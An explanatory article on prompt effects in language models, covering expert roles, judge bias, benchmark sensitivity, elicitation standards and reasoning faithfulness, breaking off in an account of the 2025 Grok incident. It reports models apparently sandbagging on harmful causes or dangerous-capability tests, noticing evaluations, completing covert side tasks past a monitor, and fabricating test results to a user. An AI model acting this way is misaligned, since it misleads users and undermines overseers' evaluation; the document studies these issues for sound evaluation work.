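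If a model already answers as competently as it can by default, adding an expert role should not change its accuracy. The losses must have some other cause, such as the role disrupting the answer format or making the prompt unlike those in post-training.

### Newer tests and newer models

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They report that adding an expert role to a request for steps raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points. The largest gain was on AQuA, where Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 23.2% with a request for steps alone to 67.3% with a role as well.

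Each AQuA question has five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing. The same model solved 86.2% of GSM8K's word problems without a role, so it could probably do the mathematics. A program searched each response for an answer in the right format, and the role may have helped mainly by leading the model to use that format.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On GSM8K, four of the five OpenAI models did slightly worse with a role than with the better of the two prompts without one. On OpenBookQA, a test of everyday science, a role raised GPT-4.1's score from 87.2% to 94.4%. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 73.2% with neither a role nor a request for steps, but only 40.0% with a role. Khan and colleagues tried all eight roles on each test with OpenAI's smaller models, then gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the role that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. Choosing the best of eight roles on the same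 questions favours the role, as picking the best of 162 does.

Ji and colleagues' study includes models from 2026, but its tasks are open-ended, so other models judged whether the answers were correct. According to the main judge's scores, a role improved correctness by 4.5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 1.6 in Gemini 3 Flash, but reduced it by 4.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When judges from other companies scored a sample of the answers, the overall effect on correctness was positive or negative depending on the judge. The judges agreed much more closely that a role made the answers more detailed and more like an expert's.

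## Expert roles and calls for effort in written work

Ji and colleagues' judges saw more detail in answers written in a role. Extra detail doesn't raise the score on a multiple-choice test, but readers of medical advice or an essay may want it or may find it distracting.

### Deeper answers that are harder to read

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered each question under four different prompts. The first gave no role, and the second gave a one-line role, such as "You are an expert economist". The third and fourth gave a longer role description from a set of 38. The third used the description closest in meaning to the question, while the fourth used one that another model, Gemini Flash, chose from a shortlist of the closest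 descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored every answer on six qualities, using a five-point scale, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

| Quality | No role | One-line role | Longer role chosen by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.728 | 4.780 |
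| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.952 | 3.957 | 3.911 |
| Overall | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

(The overall scores are the paper's own, and are slightly higher than the plain averages of the six rows.)

The overall scores barely differ because the longer role's gains in depth, safety and relevance total 0.43 points, while its losses on the other three qualities total 0.44. Whether the role helped therefore depends on what the reader values. A reader who considers only depth and clarity should prefer the answers with the longer role only if depth matters to them at least 1.2 times as much as clarity.

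Some of the lost clarity was to be expected, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the longer roles to encourage professional terminology, which makes text harder to read. But the one-line role, which didn't mention terminology, also lowered clarity by 0.18 points. Without a role, clarity was already close to the maximum of 5, so a change of style could lower it much more than raise it. Depth started much lower and had room to rise.

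Judging by the safety scores, the content of a role seems to matter more than the job title. The one-line role slightly lowered safety, while both methods with longer descriptions raised it. A longer description can include how a professional deals with risk, so it also specifies what the answer should be like.

The longer role chosen by Gemini helped slightly with advice and hurt explanations. On the 850 questions that asked for advice (for example, whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs), it raised the overall score from 4.376 to 4.403, a tiny gain on a five-point scale. On the 284 that asked for an explanation (such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation), it lowered the score from 4.435 to 4.319, a loss about four times as large. The same role did best in medicine and psychology, and having no role did best in the other four subjects. Xiao and colleagues think people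 who ask for medical or psychological advice benefit from caution and structured recommendations, whereas someone who wants to understand inflation mainly needs plain language.

The longer role descriptions also made answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. Xiao and colleagues link the gain in depth more to this change in style than to better facts, and accuracy scores didn't rise, which supports their view. They tested only one answering model, a small one from 2024, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller in current models.

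### Asking for a better text

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and reports on what went wrong in an incident, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition. The researchers changed one thing in the prompt and compared the two resulting texts.

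Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged each pair without seeing what differed between the prompts. They read each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the first-named prompt won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for effort or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
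| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| More or less preferred reward | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The call for effort stressed how important the competition was and how much depended on a good performance. It clearly improved the judges' verdicts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Its effect was much more consistent than that of any expert role on factual questions.

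Both prompts in the second comparison gave the model a role, such as essayist or translator, but one called it "world-class" and the other "skilled". The comparison therefore measures the effect of raising the standard within a role and can't show whether a role is better than none. The effect was large for essays, but for incident reports and translations the margin of error includes 50%.

A win rate shows how often one text beats another, but not by how much. If a prompt made every essay slightly better and the judges always noticed, it would win 100% of the time. Leaving out ties also makes a prompt look more effective. In the experiment with preferred rewards, 54% of all comparisons were ties. If half the comparisons in the experiment on effort had also been ties, the call for effort would have won about 38% of all comparisons and lost 12%.

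### Preferred rewards and harmful causes

Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether a model works harder for an outcome it appears to prefer. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people of a given religion or adopting one government policy instead of another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for testing. The competition prompts then told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking.

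The reward made no reliable difference for any model on any task. It also didn't matter how far apart two outcomes were in the model's ranking, or whether the models could reason before writing their essays. Texts written for a highly preferred outcome were no better than texts written for healthcare at a children's hospital, the reward used in the effort experiment. The models had room to improve, since a call for effort produced much better texts than that same hospital prompt.

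The null result differs from what a simple imitation account might have predicted. People often do better work for a cause they care about, so a model that imitates a motivated writer should improve as well. One possible reason for the result is that the prompts told the models to focus solely on the topic, which may have weakened the sponsor's effect. The sponsor still had some effect, though, since a harmful cause lowered quality under the same framing.

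For this last comparison, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers have probably trained models to avoid supporting, and compared the results with those from a competition that had no sponsor. They removed refusals before judging. The remaining texts were shorter, by 15 words in essays and 25 in incident reports. The grant abstracts, whose quality fell most, also had weaker plans for evaluating the project and managing its risks.

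Zhou and Ackerman say that the effect looks like sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, but the experiment can't establish intent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also produce half-hearted compliance when it doesn't refuse, without the underperformance being intentional. In either case, a detail unrelated to the task can make a model's work worse, and a user who sees only the finished text might not notice.

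### Longer texts, rarer words and model judges

Every score so far comes from a language model. If model judges score long texts and impressive vocabulary higher regardless of quality, a call for effort could raise scores without improving the writing. With the call for effort, essays grew by an average of 17 words, grant abstracts by 14 and incident reports by 66, and all three contained more rare words (about 10 more per thousand in essays). The judges also tended to choose the longer text of a pair.

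To find out what else had changed, Zhou and Ackerman had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare up to 120 pairs per task on specific qualities, again with the prompts hidden. After they adjusted for length, the call for effort still improved depth of argument and coherence in essays, fluency in translations, and the concreteness of recommended actions in incident reports. Most of these gains were moderate, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Seventeen words is roughly one sentence, so length alone probably doesn't explain the 84% win rate in the decided essay comparisons.

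The improvement was also uneven. Gemini compared essays on six qualities, but only depth of argument and coherence showed clear gains that also matched the judges' preferences. The other four, including the quality of examples and the treatment of counterarguments, did not. Gemini may also favor some of the same features as the judges, so its comparisons are not fully independent evidence.

The gain from "world-class" is harder to explain. Only the share of rare words in essays clearly changed, rising by about 7 per thousand. Rare-word share was only weakly related to the judges' preferences, so it probably accounts for little of the 74.4% win rate. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that many small changes added up. Most of the features they measured shifted in the direction the judges preferred in essays and grant abstracts, but only half did in incident reports and translations.

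Research on model judges suggests that a bias towards length depends on the judge and the task:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. They include Claude Haiku 4.5, which Xiao and colleagues used as their only judge and Zhou and Ackerman as one of three. The paper warns against assuming that this holds for other tasks.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler, but all five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so a preference for the longer text can also be correct.
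- Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, cite earlier findings that model judges favour longer answers more than people do. They also point out that padding can look either thorough or long-winded, so a judge may reward it or punish it.

Some judges may therefore have favored the texts written with the call for effort partly because they were longer. Researchers could test this directly by padding the texts written without the call to match the length of their counterparts, then having the same judges compare each pair again.

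None of these results concerns rare words or professional terminology. A judge that scores jargon as expertise would inflate both the depth scores in Xiao and colleagues' experiment and the win rates for "world-class". Model judges may also be poor at estimating how hard a text is for people to follow, because language models easily process specialist terms that would confuse a patient or a student. If so, the true loss of clarity could be larger than 0.35 points.

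Human raters could help settle this, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman used them. Xiao and colleagues also caution that their scores do not measure what people prefer. The raters would need to resemble the intended readers. A cardiologist can check whether advice on chest pain is right, but a patient is a better judge of whether it is clear. Researchers could also ask patients what they would do after reading each answer, which would test understanding more directly than a rating.

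### Why a stated standard helps more in writing

An exam answer is either right or wrong, so telling the model to be world-class adds no information about what the examiner wants. The instruction can help only by making the right answer more likely, and an expert role seldom does that in a model that already tries to answer correctly.

An essay prompt leaves much more open. A competent model could acceptably write a short, plain essay or a longer one with a more developed argument. Its default is a guess about what most users want, often something quick and easy to read. A call for effort specifies the task, in the sense used earlier, by indicating that this user wants more. Specification should still work when a model is already competent, and the call for effort did work on models from 2025 and 2026.

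The translations are an intermediate case, because the Chinese text fixes the content and leaves the translator free mainly in the wording. The call for effort had its smallest effect there. It made the English more fluent and better structured but did not clearly improve the accuracy of names, numbers or terminology. So even within one task, the prompt mostly improved the aspects that allow several acceptable answers.

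Selection may also contribute, since a label such as "world-class essayist" is probably a better clue to style than to correctness. People often quote essays they admire, so praise and polished writing appear together in the training text. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also used a temperature of one, unlike several of the tests of factual questions, and at that temperature a small shift between authors can show in the output.

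Extra computation is a weaker explanation, because the models wrote without a separate reasoning stage and one more sentence in an essay adds little computation.

Differences in measurement may explain some of the contrast with factual questions. A judge comparing two essays can notice a small improvement in either, but a multiple-choice score changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or the reverse. Zhou and Ackerman didn't try the call for effort on factual questions, but they did offer preferred rewards for solving programming problems, which worked no better than in writing. The models solved 57.7% of the problems with a preferred reward, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none.

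### What the AI companies advise

Anthropic has become less enthusiastic about roles. In documentation from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it called them the "most powerful way to use system prompts" and promised better accuracy in legal analysis and financial modelling. By November 2025, it described heavy-handed role prompting as often unnecessary with modern models (*Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026*, 2025). It also warned that an overly specific role can make the model less helpful, and that "You are a helpful assistant" often works better than telling the model that it is a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes.

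Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends giving Claude a role and says even a single sentence makes a difference. But it now describes the benefit as focusing the model's behaviour and tone, which fits the evidence better than a promise of accuracy.

The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* limits the role to one or two sentences on the model's function, then sets out the goal, success criteria, constraints and form of the output. The guide advises against using a personality to make up for unclear goals. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* adds that labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous, and recommends describing the writing choices behind them, such as when to offer reassurance. It also reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents. That result concerns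 code and doesn't isolate the effect of roles, but it is a reason to check whether a long role description is worth including.

Google gives roles more prominence. Its *Prompting best practices* (2026) builds a prompt from a persona, context, a format and a task. *Use system instructions*, its guide for developers, lists a persona among the things they can set, along with tone, length and the reader's level. However, Google's advice on Gemini 3 warns that the model will sometimes ignore other instructions to stay in character. A user who asks for a demanding professor and a simple explanation may therefore get a less simple explanation than they wanted.

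The companies agree more closely on describing the reader and the result. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-5.5 asks for fewer than 400 words for senior business readers, with the conclusion first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests telling the model to use plain language and match the reader's background knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports OpenAI's claim, from its guide for everyday users, that naming an audience or a format shapes the output far more than detailed instructions do. Following this advice could reduce the loss of clarity that Xiao and colleagues measured, because a role describes the writer but not the reader.

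How to ask for more effort depends on whether the user wants a more elaborate result or more reasoning. Anthropic tells users to ask explicitly if they want more than the task requires, such as a fully featured dashboard instead of a basic one. OpenAI's *Prompting* (2025), a page for ChatGPT users, suggests phrases like "think hard" to get more reasoning. But OpenAI says developers don't need such phrases when they turn on GPT-5.6's pro mode, which makes the model do more work before it answers. A setting can replace a request for more thinking, but the prompt still has to specify whether the reader wants a longer essay or a plainer one.

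Anthropic also claims that stating the desired perspective often works better than assigning a role. Its example asks for a portfolio analysis focused on risk tolerance and long-term growth, instead of telling the model to act as a financial advisor. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic gives no test results for it, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman made this comparison. A direct test could give a model the same medical questions with a cardiologist role, with a request to list warning signs and say when to seek urgent care, and with both. The role would be unnecessary if the request alone worked as well as both together. If adding the role still improved the answers, the model would be drawing on something about cardiologists that the request left out.

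## Measuring a model whose score depends on the prompt

A score depends on the model, the prompt, and the rule that decides which answers count as right. To find out whether a cardiologist role is worth adding, a researcher runs one model under several prompts and compares the scores. Researchers who compare models with each other usually fix a single prompt and report each score as if it depended on the model alone.

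### Layouts that change the score

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a score can change when the meaning of the prompt stays the same. They changed only the layout of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, for example by writing a label in capitals, changing the punctuation after it or numbering the options differently. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5.

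For each task, the researchers picked ten prompt layouts at random and subtracted the lowest score from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Larger models, more worked examples and post-training did not remove the effect.

The layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 differed by at least two points under one layout, another layout reversed their order by at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant with 1,000 questions, so two teams using different layouts could have published opposite conclusions. Giving every model the same layout doesn't solve the problem, because a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

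### Better scoring and newer models

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the effect came from the scoring. A scoring program often compares the probabilities of the options or searches the response for a fixed format, as in the tests of expert roles, and it can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the models with these methods where they could, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written response with the correct answer.

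With the usual scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between the templates' orderings of the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

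On multiple-choice questions, the switch to a judge also let the models write an answer instead of having a program compare probabilities, and some of the improvement may come from that second change. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are easier to interpret because the models wrote out their answers under both methods. A program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as consistent as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for each. Careful scoring therefore matters, but it doesn't always require a language model.

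Individual answers changed more than total scores did. Human graders checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52%. A total can stay steady while many answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

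A judging model also needs a prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a trial of two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o mini chose the same answer under both prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise figure. Choosing between two answers is also harder than checking one against a known solution, a task on which Hua and colleagues' two judges gave nearly identical scores. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) sensibly argues that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity to its prompt. Some judges also have biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

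In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models with rougher changes. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks by adding typos or spacing errors, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, adding material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

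| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues mostly agree with Hua and colleagues about rewording, although the two studies' conclusions seem to conflict. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are still sensitive to the prompt. In their tests, paraphrases lowered scores by about a point or less for every model except GPT-5. Typos and spacing errors, which Hua and colleagues didn't test, lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points.

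The table probably exaggerates the typical loss. It gives the worst change of each kind, and some changes will look bad by chance. The models also had to answer with a single letter. However, in a separate test with three kinds of word-level change, letting Claude Opus 4.5 work step by step raised its accuracy but only reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A loss of a few points matters most when models have similar scores. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a change in ranking.

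Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. Let q be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets a particular question right. If each answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, then

variance of all results = variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, while the second is large when the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The second term made up roughly half of the total in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Some of that share may come from random sampling, because the researchers ran each version only once.

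These shares do not directly measure how much the score changes between prompts. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model always gets 85 right, always gets 5 wrong and gets each of the other 10 right under half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 90% and the total variance is 0.09, of which 0.025, or 28%, comes from the prompt. Yet the model could score exactly 90% under every prompt if it got five of those ten questions right each time, though not always the same five.

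On some tests, the prompt no longer makes a measurable difference. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models scored 97–99% on the American law school admission test, whether they were given no added prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a statistical test on 1,037 questions showed that scores differed by less than two points between prompts. The small models showed no significant differences either, but their results varied too much to rule out differences of more than two points. A prompt also can't raise scores much when they are already so close to 100%.

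Current models therefore seem to handle reworded prompts well when the scoring accepts a correct answer in any form. Typos still lower their scores, and a format that gives them no room to write can too.

### Three questions an evaluator may ask

The right prompts for a test depend on what the score is for.

| Question | Prompts to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do as deployed? | The product's own system prompt, tools, settings and filters, with messages like those of real users | The score of that configuration |
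| How well does it do on average over reasonable prompts? | A varied sample, chosen before anyone sees the scores | The mean and the spread |
| What is the best it can do? | The strongest prompts, tools and settings that testers can find | The best score, checked on new questions, and the effort spent |

A company choosing an assistant for its customers needs test results for the deployed product, because safeguards can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's own tests, gives an example. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. When a filter blocks Fable on a sensitive subject, an older model takes over the conversation. Anthropic therefore repeated its behaviour audit with the filters on, and found slightly worse behaviour on several measures because some of the replacement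 models were less well aligned.

Even when a test uses an exact copy of the product, the model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, of all recent Claude models, the next versions of Fable and Mythos most often remarked that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic, it is harder to predict how they will behave in real use as a result.

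An average over many prompts is better for comparing models in general, since it doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky wording. Someone still has to decide which prompts are reasonable. A set of tidy paraphrases written by GPT-4o, for instance, would miss the typos that real users make. Testing many prompts in full is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the range of scores. It tries layouts on small batches of questions and tests those that look best on more questions, then searches for the worst in the same way. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 layouts for less than $10 per task on average.

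Safety testers often want to know the best a model can do, because someone who wants to misuse it can keep trying prompts. Solving a problem under any prompt shows that the model has the ability, unless luck or a leaked answer explains the success. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, misunderstood the task or given a right answer that the scorer missed. Maia-2, for example, played weak moves at a low rating even though it could play stronger ones. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for uncovering hidden abilities, notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release.

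A rough calculation shows how little one failure proves. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that a model with the ability would show it under 60% of reasonable prompts. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

After failures under five unrelated prompts, it falls to about 1%. But if all five prompts share a flaw, such as requiring a single-letter answer, the four extra failures add very little evidence.

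### A gain of five points on 200 questions

Suppose a developer tests an old prompt and a new one on the same 200 questions. With the new prompt, the model corrects 24 of its earlier errors but misses 14 questions it had answered correctly. The net gain is 10 questions, or 5 percentage points.

The other 162 results are the same under both prompts, so they can't show which one is better. The uncertainty comes from the 38 that changed. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from one set of 200 questions to another, is

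√(24 + 14 − 10²/200) / 200 = √37.5 / 200 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 11. The new prompt may well be better, but these data are also compatible with no difference.

A more intuitive way to reach the same result is to treat each changed answer as a coin toss. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In 38 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 comes up about 14% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test, and Sclar and colleagues used a version of it to check their reversals.

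Using the same questions for both prompts makes the comparison more precise. If the developer had tested the old and new prompts on separate sets of 200 questions, and they had scored 60% and 65%, the standard error of the difference would have been about 4.8 points. The developer would need about 590 questions, each answered under both prompts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points if answers changed at the same rate.

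If the model samples its answers at random, some results will change even when the prompt doesn't. Running the old prompt twice shows how many. If 30 answers change between two identical runs, most of the 38 changes in the comparison are probably due to random sampling rather than the new wording.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Developers usually try more than one new prompt. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts, and any two give different results on 38 of the 200 questions. Chance then moves each prompt's score by about 2.2 points relative to the others, and the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. With 100 prompts, the excess is about 5.5 points. Because the prompts are equally good, any improvement the developers announced would come entirely from picking the highest score.

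The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another. With 200 questions, the developers could use 100 to compare the prompts and the other 100 to test the winner. The second score isn't inflated, because those questions weren't used to choose the prompt. It is less precise, though, because it comes from only 100 questions, so a larger set is better. The developers also must not switch prompts whenever the second score is disappointing, since they would then be using the second set to choose the prompt too.

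A fair comparison between models also requires putting the same effort into finding a good prompt for each. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines six small embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find similar ones. With about 40 prompts to choose from for each task, the right choice could rank any of the six first, even those that came last with the standard prompt. A developer who optimized the prompt for only one model could move that model up several places.

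Safety testers may accept an inflated score, because they mainly want to avoid underestimating a model. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent did ordinary work on a computer while trying to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Anthropic used a program to search for prompts that helped the agent succeed, then reported each model's result under its best prompt. The search markedly raised the success rates of Mythos 5.1 and all but one comparison model. With extended reasoning turned off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 22% of attempts. Prompts can therefore still greatly affect a 2026 model's performance on long tasks, even if rewording an exam question hardly changes its score.

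### What evaluators and rules require

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting or other methods. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power. Elicitation methods include writing better prompts, providing tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize each other's work.

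The institute's staff follow a checklist for these experiments. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test data from leaking and record both positive and negative results. They also look for gross failures to fix, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. The appropriate amount of effort depends partly on the threat, since a skilled attacker can get more out of a model than a beginner can.

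METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wrote guidelines for its own tests of how well models can act autonomously. METR (2024) suggests that the guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's abilities. According to a short summary, *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, testers first make a basic effort at elicitation, then study how the model fails and work on those failures to estimate what others could achieve. METR also warns that testers will overestimate the model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious.

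The European Union makes similar demands in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers models that could pose large-scale risks, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

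The chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires developers who sign the code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, which concerns the best the model can do. They must also test it with the tools and other software it is expected to have in normal use, which is closer to measuring what it does as deployed.

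The chapter also says testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. It gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. It lists these signs of a sound test: large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, test questions kept out of the training data, and repeated runs with varied prompts. An example safety framework by METR (2025), partly derived from the code, also includes state-of-the-art elicitation.

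Models can also underperform selectively, and the chapter requires developers to minimize this risk as well.

In its system card, Anthropic reports that refusals tended to lower the model's scores in several tests of whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore took some scores from an earlier version with the training against harmful answers removed. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not affect its conclusions.

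Anthropic also had a model check 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities for signs of deliberate underperformance, and it found none. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic calls the check lightweight and a grader that only reads transcripts may miss underperformance that leaves no trace in the text.

The testers' skills can affect the result. When experts rated how much the model could help with chemical weapons, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. The experts may have applied different standards, but a group of scientists at Anthropic who tried a similar exercise reported that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. A novice's failure with a model may therefore be weak evidence of what an expert could do with it.

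### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A model's chain of thought can explain why a new prompt changed an answer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the answer.

Reasoning models do depend on what they write, since their accuracy dropped sharply when He and colleagues removed their chains of thought. *Brittlebench* adds weaker evidence. When Romanou and colleagues introduced typos and similar errors, GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning lower. Higher ratings correlated with more correct answers, but this doesn't show that better reasoning caused them, because a judge may rate reasoning higher simply for reaching the right answer.

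Written reasoning can also explain an answer that would otherwise be misleading. In one of Anthropic's honesty tests, a system prompt pushed Mythos 5.1 to make false claims, for example that the moon landing was faked. The model sometimes complied, but its chain of thought described the claim as false and the request as low-harm. A tester who saw only the answer might have attributed it to a gap in the model's knowledge.

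Other cases in the system card show reasoning that leaves out something important. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words the network's internal state at one point in a text. A Claude model then looked for places where these descriptions differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written, and people reviewed the results.

In one case, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had already decided. In another, it told a user that one version of a game's computer opponent had won "decisively" in the model's test runs, but the model had no way to run the game. The descriptions labeled this passage a fabrication. In a third case, the model supported a distressed user over many simulated months. The descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned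 grading.

The third case suggests that a model can treat a conversation as a test long before it writes that it is being tested. If so, searching its chain of thought for words like "test" or "evaluation" would underestimate how often this happens.

These examples do not show how common unfaithful reasoning is. Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, and the internal states came from an early version of the model. The descriptions also come from a trained system and may be wrong. Newer models are not necessarily easier to read. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

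Evaluators can check a model's stated reason by changing the prompt. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it followed a worked example, they can replace only the example and run the same questions again. A paired comparison then shows how many answers changed, and in which direction. If hardly any did, the example probably didn't produce the answers, unless something else in the prompt would have led the model to the same ones.

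## The Grok prompt change of July 2025 and other side effects of context

Changing one part of a prompt and rerunning the model can also show why a product went wrong. xAI did this in July 2025 after its chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on the social network X.

### Sixteen hours of outdated instructions

X users call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and Grok replies in the same thread. Its context therefore contains posts by strangers as well as xAI's instructions.

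In a statement on 12 July, xAI traced the problem to an update made at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July to the code that supplies Grok's input. The update added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt but did not change the language model. Some were harmless, such as answering in the language of the post and admitting when an answer was a guess. Others told Grok to mention any related news, to be extremely skeptical, and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The instructions stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on the afternoon of 8 July.

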